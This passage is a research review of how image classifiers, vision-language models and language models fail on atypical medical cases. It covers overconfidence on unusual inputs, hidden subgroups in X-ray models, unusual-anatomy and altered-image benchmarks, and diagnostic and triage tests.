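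In their survey of later research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that the field still tends to confuse valid unusual cases with bad data. Both are hard to learn and get high memorisation scores, so a team that deletes the hardest examples to clean its data may also delete atypical patients. Feldman's argument suggests that no algorithm can always tell the two apart when there is only one example of a kind, though a doctor often can by going back to the patient's troponin results.

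### Atypical cases and overconfidence

Errors on atypical cases would do less harm if the model gave a warning. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, found that models tend to be too confident on just these cases. They defined the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(x | y)

This means finding the class y under which the input is most probable and measuring how improbable the input is even under that class. Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimated them from the network's representations of its training data, taken just before the last layer. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with a different centre for each class but the same spread for all. For language models, they used how improbable the prompt was under the model.

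They then sorted inputs from the most to the least typical. As atypicality rose, accuracy fell and *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse. This held for image classifiers, a text classifier and Alpaca 7B, a small language model. Even at similar confidence, the models were less accurate on atypical inputs than on typical ones, so a doctor who saw only the confidence would trust the model too much on unusual patients.

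This overconfidence can occur even when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a much simpler method, in the case where the model has the right mathematical form. The model is overconfident on average, and more so for inputs further from the centre of the data or when there are fewer training examples. The overconfidence that Su and colleagues found on new subtypes seems to be a more severe form of the same problem.

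A common way to correct overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a model's scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical inputs needed larger numbers than typical ones, so a single setting could improve calibration on average and make it worse for some groups. Their own method changes the correction with atypicality:

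log P_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) · log P_old(y | x) + S_y + constant

Here φ is a quadratic function of atypicality, S_y is an adjustment for each class, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method improved calibration across levels of atypicality. On image data with balanced classes, it did about as well as another method that has millions of parameters, with only three more parameters than there are classes.

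When applied to a classifier of skin conditions, the method improved accuracy and calibration for every skin-tone group, without using the photographs' skin-tone labels. Its accuracy on the worst group was 69%. Ordinary temperature scaling reached 63% on its best group, as did a version that fitted a separate temperature to each group.

The gain in accuracy does not clearly show that measuring atypicality helps. Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first, so neither of the other methods could have improved accuracy. The new method can because it includes the adjustment S_y, which does not depend on how atypical the photograph is. A fairer comparison would have included a method with class adjustments but no measure of atypicality.

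Measuring atypicality can also help when a model gives a list of possible answers instead of one. Standard methods choose the length of the list so that it contains the right answer in, say, 95% of all cases. On ImageNet, the lists met that target overall but fell short for atypical images. Setting separate thresholds by atypicality and confidence improved the results for those images. The average list shrank from 21.3 labels to 15.6 with one method but grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with another.

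The most serious weakness for medicine is that the definition of atypicality uses whichever class fits the input best. Suppose a woman is having a heart attack that looks exactly like gastritis. Her record is very probable under "gastritis", so her atypicality score is low and the model's confidence stays high. The score can flag a patient who looks like nobody in the training data, but not one who looks like a typical case of the wrong disease.

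## Do models that read images miss unusual forms of familiar things?

Models that read images miss unusual forms of familiar things, in some tests more than half the time. The first clear evidence came from X-ray models that sort images into a few fixed classes. Researchers have since also tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

### Fractures and collapsed lungs

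Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) coined the term "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It describes a model that performs well on average across a class but poorly on a subgroup within it. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and hazier tumours, some near the middle of the chest and some near its edge.

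One of their examples was a model that detects hip fractures. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by position and appearance so that the team could calculate the model's sensitivity for each kind. It was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for subtle ones. At these rates, the model missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of them were cervical, although only one in eight of all the fractures was cervical.

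For other examples the team used the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. Such a model gives each image a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. A lower threshold finds more true cases but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

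The most worrying example is the collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. A model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected it with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the trapped air out. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one.

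Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so the typical case was a patient whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The "atypical" patients, those without drains, were still in danger, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. A hospital would want the model mainly for these patients, and they would be the majority in an emergency department, where most people arrive untreated. The model would do worse there than its test score suggested, because it is weaker on patients without drains and they would make up more of the cases.

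The model seems to have used the drain as a shortcut, but the study doesn't prove it. The team compared different patients and did not remove drains from images to see whether the scores changed. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of the images.

A model can also do worst on a common subgroup. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", one model had an AUC of 0.91 overall. Its AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal class, but only 0.76 for images showing worn joints, which made up 43%. The signs of wear are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of the worn-joint images as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which makes labels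 taken from ordinary practice least reliable for those findings.

### Darker skin

Patients with dark skin are the best-known example of a subgroup whose results an average can hide. Pictures of dark skin are scarce in medical textbooks, and for a long time few developers tested their models on it. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) presents Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a test set of 656 photographs of skin lesions on light, medium and dark skin, each with a laboratory diagnosis.

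Existing skin models had AUCs 27% to 36% lower on these photographs than in their original tests, and all of them did worse on dark skin than on light skin. The models also did poorly on the uncommon diseases in the set, so skin colour explains only part of the overall drop.

Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin. Many data sets take their labels from dermatologists looking at photographs, so the dermatologists' mistakes can end up in the training data. When the team trained the models further on DDI photographs, the gap between light and dark skin closed. The photographs of dark skin therefore contained the information a model needed, but the earlier models had not learned to use it.

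### Six fingers and one kidney

Researchers can ask a vision-language model almost any question about an image, so they can test it on anatomy that no one trained it to classify. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) built AdversarialAnatomyBench, a test they later revised. It has 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of ordinary anatomy, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and photographs. One patient has six fingers on a hand, another has two kidneys fused into one, and another has a heart that points to the right. The questions, such as how many fingers the hand has, need very little medical knowledge.

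The 25 models averaged 71% on ordinary anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Three medical students with little experience of radiology averaged 91.2% and 83.0%. The table gives the results for the students and six of the models. Its last column shows how often each gave the answer for ordinary anatomy when the image showed unusual anatomy.

| | Correct on ordinary anatomy | Correct on unusual anatomy | Ordinary answer to an unusual image |
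|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

Most of the wrong answers would have been right for an ordinary patient. GPT-5 misread 56% of the unusual images, and seven out of eight of those errors were of this kind. Across the 25 models, such answers made up 41% to 95% of errors. The models counted two kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient had a single fused one, and five fingers in 74% of cases where there were more. About two thirds of the students' errors were of the same kind, but the students made far fewer errors.

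The performance gap alone is a poor guide to which model is best. Gemma 3 4B has the smallest gap, seven points, because it does badly on ordinary anatomy too. MedGemma 4B, which has the same architecture but also has medical training, scored 26 points higher than Gemma on ordinary anatomy and four points lower on unusual anatomy. Its medical training seems to have taught it mainly about ordinary anatomy.

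Mayer and colleagues tried several ways to raise accuracy on unusual anatomy. Larger models did hardly any better on these images. In the Qwen3-VL family of open models, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on ordinary anatomy from 71.0% to 78.0%, but on unusual anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. A prompt warning that the image might show a rare case raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it by six points in the eighth. More reasoning before the answer made almost no difference. GPT-5 got 42.9% of the unusual images right at its lowest reasoning setting and 43.0% at its highest.

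When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, leading models used it for only 2.5% of the unusual images, slightly less often than for the ordinary ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers, which were too confident on atypical inputs.

Expecting the usual answer isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose that one hand in 1,000 has six fingers and that a model counts correctly 99% of the time, always answering five or six. If it counts six, the probability that the hand really has six fingers is

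(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

With ordinary patients, such a model would be right to answer "five" even after counting six. A person looking at a clear photograph makes far fewer counting errors and can trust the count. So the less accurately a model reads images, the more sense it makes to rely on what is usual. That policy scores badly on the test because half of the images are unusual, and it would also do badly in any clinic where the unusual patients matter most.

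### Two ways to reverse the gap

In two further experiments, the models did better on unusual than on ordinary anatomy, but not because they had become better at recognising it.

One prompt said that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave the answer that would be correct in that case, and told the model to answer differently only if the image clearly contradicted it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on unusual images but fell from 80% to 42% on ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed by about as much, and Llama 4 Maverick's by much less.

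The rise means little, because the prompt contained the right answer for the unusual images. The fall is more informative, because it shows that GPT-5 accepted a false statement about more than half of the ordinary images, even though it could usually describe the anatomy correctly. It did not ignore the images completely, since it would then have scored zero on the ordinary ones instead of 42%. In a hospital, a referral note could provide a similar hint, and a wrong note might mislead the model about an ordinary scan.

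In the other experiment, the team wrote questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images. For an ultrasound scan from a pregnancy, the models had to decide whether a single resuscitation team for newborns would be enough at the birth, which depended on how many babies the scan showed. GPT-5 answered correctly for 88.6% of the unusual images and only 22.9% of the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% and 42.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 77.1% and 20.0%.

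The models' written reasoning suggested that they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for unusual anatomy and wrong for ordinary anatomy. In some cases they described findings that were not in the image to justify the choice. Always choosing the cautious option, without looking at the images, would give an average accuracy of 50% across the two kinds of case. The three models averaged between 49% and 61%.

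A hospital that tested these models only on unusual patients would have thought them excellent. In use, the models would have led to extra tests for many ordinary patients, just as a rule that flags everyone with nausea would. A test set of unusual cases therefore also needs ordinary cases with the same questions.

The researchers also asked whether anything in an image was atypical, and most models answered yes for most of the unusual images and most of the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 99 of the 100 unusual images but described the right abnormality in only about a third of them. Some of the ordinary images may have contained other abnormalities, so some of the yes answers for them may have been correct. The clinical questions were also few, and the answers were sensitive to wording. Mayer and colleagues regard those results as preliminary.

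### Five-legged pumas

Real examples of unusual anatomy are scarce, so other researchers have altered pictures of everyday things, which gives them pairs of images that differ in only one respect. But a six-fingered hand is more like an atypical patient than an altered picture of a puma with five legs, which a model may never have to recognise.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, added a leg to each of 91 animals and a stripe or a curve to the logos of shoe brands, and made similar changes to flags, chess positions and game boards. They also changed optical illusions so that the famous answer was wrong. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers were the ones that would be right for the familiar versions. For animal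 legs their accuracy was 2.12%. They averaged about 11% on the six tasks other than the illusions, which raised the overall average because they were yes-or-no questions that guessing gets right half the time.

People who saw a picture of an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. People who saw it for only a fifth of a second were right 50% of the time, and more of them gave the animal's usual number. The models made the same kind of error, but even the people with less time did far better than the models.

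Patterns within an image misled the models, as did their knowledge of the world. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. No model could have memorised these grids, yet accuracy on the odd cell was only 22%, and more than half of the wrong answers matched the pattern. Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% when the researchers removed or changed the background.

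*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The altered pictures included a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. The majority vote of 25 people was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, but one person alone would probably make more mistakes.

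The two tests differ too much to treat the rise from 17% to about 50% between 2025 and 2026 as progress. Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models four possible answers to choose from, although accuracy was nearly as high (46.8%) when the models had to supply the number themselves. Many of the changes in that test were also larger than one extra leg. The models gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when an alteration removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it added parts. Accuracy was 20% for bugs and 82% for houses.

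If models tend to fill in what is missing from a familiar picture, they could also have more trouble recognizing heart attacks without chest pain than heart attacks with an extra symptom. But the studies of altered pictures did not test whether how well a model counts legs predicts how well it diagnoses patients, so we shouldn't assume that it does.

The effect of model size varied between tests. In one family of open models, Vo and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter version was less accurate than the 7-billion one and gave the familiar answer more often (68% against 53%). In *CounterCount*, larger models did better in most families. Together with the flat results for unusual anatomy, these findings suggest that size has no consistent effect and that training matters more.

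Results from models trained to point at objects support that view. Moondream-2B, a very small model that counts by marking the position of each object, got 74% of the altered animals right, while the leading models got almost none. Another such model, Molmo-72B, got 90% right when it pointed, but it pointed on only about half of the questions and often gave the familiar number without checking.

Longer reasoning gave small or uneven gains in these tests. It raised accuracy by about four points in the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested. In the study of five-legged animals, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. Models may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall does not show that long reasoning lowers accuracy.

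Two other studies also found that models were usually less accurate on altered pictures than on the originals. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small model was right about 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only six of the altered versions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 15.1% for counting and from 60.8% to 31.5% for medical images, but rose from 72.6% to 85.1% for industrial images.

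### The models of late 2026

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. The commercial models in the anatomy test, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all date from 2025. GPT-5 scored 30.72% overall on the test of altered animals and logos, and 4.76% on animal legs. *CounterCount* used models from 2026 but switched off their reasoning for the main results.

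Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of Gemini 4. His test concerns absent lesions rather than unusual-looking ones. He used software to erase polyps, tumours and other findings from medical images and fill the gaps with realistic tissue, then asked questions such as "Is there a polyp?" Because the wording suggests that there is one, a model that relies on the wording will say yes, much as a model that relies on ordinary anatomy will count five fingers.

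The nine models reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions as present. They recognised 83% to 89% of the real ones. To check that they were not just reacting to signs of editing, Gurram also erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. He then calculated

evidence sensitivity gap = P("absent" or "refer" | lesion erased) − P("absent" or "refer" | other patch erased)

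where "refer" means passing the case to a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. A small model that he had trained on edited images of this kind scored 0.76.

The size of the failure is uncertain, because the software may not have removed every sign of disease. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images had been edited, reported a lesion in 54.7% of their readings of images with the lesions erased, which is within the range of the models' results. The evidence is better for images from inside the colon, where the physicians' readings suggested that the erasure had worked. In those images, the leading models reported 45% of the erased polyps, while the specially trained model reported 1%.

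The specially trained model had its own serious weakness: it found none of 48 collapsed lungs in a new set of patients. Gurram traced this mainly to the first stage of its training, which included only four images of the condition. After he added patients with collapsed lungs to every stage, the model found 53 of 100 in new patients, and its main results stayed the same.

The newest models still give answers that the image doesn't support. It's less clear whether they still miss fused kidneys and sixth fingers as often as GPT-5 did, because the anatomy results don't include the newest models.

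### Seeing or answering?

A model that answers "five" when asked to count the fingers on a six-fingered hand may have failed to detect the sixth finger, or it may have detected it and still given that answer. In a vision-language model, the *vision encoder*, which turns the image into numbers, is usually separate from the language model that writes the answer. Researchers can check either part for information about the sixth finger, at least in open models.

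The best evidence that models lose visual information before they answer comes from LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, on the output of the model's vision encoder to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The probe was right 95% of the time, but the complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

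This doesn't settle the matter even for that model. The probe learned from more than 5,000 labelled pictures made for this one distinction, and because an image generator had added the fifth legs, it may partly have learned to recognise traces of the editing. When the researchers replaced the animals with plain rectangles, for which models have no strong bias, the complete model could tell four from five only 66% of the time, so it was poor at counting as well as biased.

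If a few solved examples in the prompt correct a model's error, the model must already have been able to pick up the necessary detail from the image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such examples in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using questions about number, colour, shape, direction and position. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on altered images and by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about six points for counting but did not fall for the other tasks, which suggests that, outside counting, the examples did not merely lead the model to treat every picture as altered.

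Examples helped less in other tests. For unusual anatomy, showing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick one ordinary and one unusual example did not close the gap. For five-legged animals, two examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 25%, and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised it to 61%. OpenAI's o4-mini barely improved with the examples, and its reasoning sometimes contradicted their labels. Two examples may be too few, but medical images may also be harder for models to read.

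*CounterCount* found that two open models gave more weight to the parts of an image being counted when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. Increasing that weight improved accuracy across the open models. But the average gain was only 3.3 points, with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model, while the gap between ordinary and altered pictures was 42 points. The models had therefore left some of the evidence unused, though this method recovered very little of it.

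Other results suggest that the models fail to see the unusual forms. Mayer and colleagues asked two models to draw a box around each kidney, finger or other structure instead of stating a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 84% of the ordinary images but only 10% of the unusual ones, so the error arose before the model had to state a number. But the same language model produces the boxes, so its expectations could influence them too.

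The team also compared how the vision encoders of two open models represented images. For nine of the ten most common questions, the closest pair of one ordinary and one unusual image was closer than a typical pair of ordinary images. This is weak evidence, because the closest of many pairs will usually be closer than an average pair, and the researchers averaged over the whole image, which could easily obscure one extra finger.

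Gurram also used linear probes on his specially trained model. They separated erased lesions from intact ones hardly any better than the model's own answers did. The model seems to use nearly all the information it extracts from the images, but it still misses 15% to 20% of real lesions in unedited ones. For this model at least, the remaining problem is that it extracts too little information.

The cause of these errors probably varies with the model and the picture. Larger open models often seem to detect enough detail in a picture of an altered animal or road sign to answer correctly, but still give the answer that fits the usual form. Poor vision probably accounts for more of the errors on medical images, where the evidence is often faint. Outside researchers can't examine the vision encoders of the leading commercial models, so they can only infer from the answers what those models detected.

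## Do language models miss familiar illnesses described in unusual ways?

When a patient's symptoms are already described in words, a model doesn't have to find them in an image. If it misses a heart attack without chest pain, either it mishandled the description or the description left out necessary information.

Language models miss some common illnesses in unusual patients, but the best-known tests give only indirect evidence of how often. One changes the patient's disease as well as the description. Another, which made headlines in 2026, mostly measures how urgently a chatbot treats one patient with asthma.

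### Early results

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on written accounts of 25 real patients whose common diseases had presented atypically. A Japanese medical journal had published the cases a week earlier, so GPT-4 had almost certainly not seen them in training. GPT-4 received each patient's history, examination and laboratory results, and listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two physicians had graded how atypical each case was, from 1 (closest to typical) to 4 (markedly atypical).

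| Grade | Cases | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis among the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17% | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 22% | 44% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 0% | 17% |

The decline looks steep, but the groups are so small that one case changes a group's percentage by 11 to 25 points. The figures also contain mistakes. The paper's list of cases shows five successes in the mildest group, which would make its success rate 83% instead of the reported 67%, and only that count agrees with the reported total of 11 out of 25. Elsewhere the text gives 3/12 where the correct figure must be 3/25, and 7% where the table has 17%.

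Shikino and colleagues report a barely significant difference between the two less atypical grades and the two more atypical ones (p = 0.048). Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with so few cases, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the counts in their case list.

The diseases also differ between grades. The least atypical group includes asthma and a bowel inflammation caused by a drug, while the most atypical includes leukaemia, rectal cancer and a torn aorta. The study had no typical cases of the same diseases for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from how the patients presented. For the only heart attack in the set, in a 55-year-old woman, GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis second.

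A larger study, which also included typical patients, tested a *symptom checker*, a program that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* (Harada, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) covered 381 people who came to a Japanese hospital's clinic without an appointment and were admitted within 30 days. They had answered about 20 questions on a tablet in the waiting room, and the program had listed ten possible diagnoses. The list included the right one for 53.7% of the 298 typical patients and 14.5% of the 83 atypical ones. After adjustment for age, sex, the number of complaints, the year and whether the disease was common, the odds that the list included the right diagnosis were 6.9 times as high for typical patients (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 14.2).

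That gap is very large, and the program did not become more accurate over the three years of the study. But the same two researchers decided which patients were atypical and judged whether the program's list was right. They classified patients using the history the program had recorded, so a patient with ordinary symptoms who answered the questions badly could count as atypical, and the program would probably fail on her too. The company behind the checker hasn't disclosed how it works, so it is unclear how far the result applies to language models.

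### Changing the decisive clue

A better-controlled test keeps most of a case the same and changes one thing. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases built this way. It is named after the *Einstellung effect*, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when the problem calls for a different one.

The cases come from DDXPlus, a large collection of artificial patient records covering 49 diseases. A language model turned each record into a first-person account. It then replaced the evidence that best separated the true diagnosis from its closest rival with evidence for the rival, so the edited case has a different correct diagnosis.

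In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker with a family history of collapsed lung has sudden knife-like chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the right answer is another collapsed lung. In the edited version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the right answer is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs.

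Chen and colleagues' main measure, the *bias trap rate*, is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the edited case. GPT-5 got 54.3% of the originals right, or about 2,923 cases. On the edited versions of these, it gave the old diagnosis in about 1,516 cases (51.9%), the right one in about 849 (29%), and some third diagnosis in the remaining 19% or so.

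In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the changed evidence. In the rest, the reasoning mentioned the evidence but gave it too little thought or explained it away. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these types, and people checked some of its decisions.

Most of these edited cases are probably not atypical presentations in the usual sense. The young man with a previous clot has a fairly ordinary pulmonary embolism and a misleading family history. His case is difficult because it closely resembles another disease, as with the "chameleon" features that Harada and Kawamura's review of diagnostic errors described. A model could do badly on such cases and still recognise a painless heart attack, where the usual evidence is missing and no single clue is enough to make the diagnosis.

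### Are stronger models easier to trap?

Chen and colleagues argue that better models have stronger expectations, which makes a first impression harder to override. Their results support this much less clearly than they claim. The table shows six of the models. The last three columns break down the edited versions of the cases that each model got right before editing.

| Model | Originals right | Old answer | Right answer | Another diagnosis |
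|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate of the six models, but only because it so often gives a wrong diagnosis other than the trap. GPT-5 is level with the best of the other models when we count correct answers instead. Chen and colleagues also report no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness.

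The choice of cases makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers kept only records in which the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its rival differed by less than half a percentage point. If those probabilities take the whole record into account, even a perfect doctor would be close to guessing between the two, and the 54% figure is a poor measure of GPT-5's ordinary diagnostic skill. The trap rate also excludes every pair in which the model chose the rival from the start. In the remaining pairs, the model already leaned towards the original diagnosis, so it was more likely to give that diagnosis again.

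Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) voted on whether each edited case pointed to its new diagnosis, and a pair needed at least two votes for approval. The same three models then took the test. Approving the pairs should have raised their scores, if it had any effect, but a model that tends to agree with any proposed diagnosis could approve a doubtful case and later lose a mark for a reasonable answer.

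Doubtful cases probably don't explain most of the errors, because four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% acceptable. But they were checking a proposed diagnosis, which is easier than finding one. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with doctors working on the same cases, and doctors might get some of them wrong too. For instance, they would want a chest X-ray before ruling out a collapsed lung in the young man.

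*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), by Jonathan Kim, Anna Podlasek and colleagues, had already linked medical errors by language models to the Einstellung effect. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that models use statistical shortcuts where they should reason. MedEinst adds a check that the model can solve the original case, which rules out the possibility that it can't follow such a description at all. The check doesn't show that the model knows the second disease equally well.

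### An agent that checks the evidence

Chen and colleagues also built a system to reduce these errors. Their ECR-Agent uses the open model Qwen3-32B and works in several steps. The model first lists five likely diagnoses. Separately, it records which findings are present, absent or not mentioned, so that its first impression does not decide what it notices. It then searches medical databases for evidence that would tell the five diseases apart, and gives each disease a score:

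score = w₁ · (findings that match) − w₂ · (findings that conflict) − w₃ · (expected findings that are missing)

The w's are weights that the researchers set. Finally, the model looks up similar solved cases, then chooses a diagnosis based on those cases, the scores and its first impression. The stored cases resemble the remembered patients of exemplar theory, and the system's summaries of each disease resemble illness scripts.

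The agent got 69.5% of the original cases right, compared with 40.3% for Qwen3-32B alone, and the trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%. But among pairs where the original was solved, success on the edited case rose only from 29% to 35%. Most of the overall gain came from solving more originals. The agent had also learned from 853 training cases in the same collection, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, while the other models had no examples.

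The scoring rule could make truly atypical patients harder to diagnose. Chest pain is the most expected finding in a heart attack, so the third term would lower the score for "heart attack" in a patient without it. In the example of the young man, the agent lowered the score for a collapsed lung because his account did not mention an X-ray showing one, although a patient describing his symptoms is unlikely to have had that X-ray yet.

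### Real patients who differ from each other

In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used intensive-care records to study different forms of the same disease in real patients. For each of 200 diagnoses, they chose the 20 measurements most useful for identifying it, then looked for pairs of patients who shared the diagnosis but differed widely on those measurements. The models received 448 measurements from each patient's first day in intensive care and had to say whether the patient had the disease.

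No model recognised the disease in more than 53% of these patients. GPT-4o recognised it in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that models reject a diagnosis when the patient doesn't fit the usual pattern.

The paper's table makes that conclusion doubtful. Nine of the 13 models scored higher on these dissimilar pairs than on a basic test of single patients. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the basic test also includes patients without the disease, but they don't show a general drop. Two patients can also differ from each other without both being atypical, since one may be a textbook case or so ill that the diagnosis is obvious.

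The models may also have missed cases because they answered yes only when they gave the disease a probability of at least 50%, and many sick patients fell just below that. When Yu and colleagues lowered the threshold to between 43% and 48%, the models recognised 10 to 15 percentage points more of the sick patients. GPT-4o recognised 65% of them, up from 52%. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones, was about 0.83 in every part of the test.

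So GPT-4o often rated the disease as possible, but its threshold for answering yes was too high. The AUC is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because calculating it requires patients without the disease, and the dissimilar pairs contain none. The researchers must have added healthy patients from elsewhere, and the result depends on which ones.

A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Yu and colleagues chose the threshold at which a model makes errors at the same rate on sick and healthy patients. If GPT-4o misses 35% of sick patients there, it must also wrongly flag about 35% of healthy patients, up from about 15%.

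### Two emergencies behind one headline

A misplaced threshold may also explain the most widely reported failure of a medical chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 patient scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood tests and one without, making 60 descriptions. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, and collected 960 responses.

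For each description, the chatbot had to choose A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to an emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right answers using published guidelines.

The chatbot *under-triaged* 52% of the emergencies (33 of 64 responses), meaning that it rated them as less urgent than they were. All 64 responses concerned just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The 52% excludes four textbook emergencies that the researchers added after the first round of peer review.

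| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke | 32 | 0 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 32 | 0 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 32 | 0 |
| Torn aorta | 32 | 0 |

The chatbot therefore failed mainly on one patient with asthma. Across all six emergencies, 17% of its responses under-triaged the patient. That isn't a good estimate of its real error rate either, because it depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The rate might have been close to 90% if all six had been asthma attacks, or zero if all six had been strokes.

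A reviewer made a similar objection in the published peer reviews and added that the outcome hardly changed across the 16 variants of each description. Asking 16 nearly identical questions about the same patient is closer to running one test than 16. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the sample was small but argued that the failures were clear and could harm patients.

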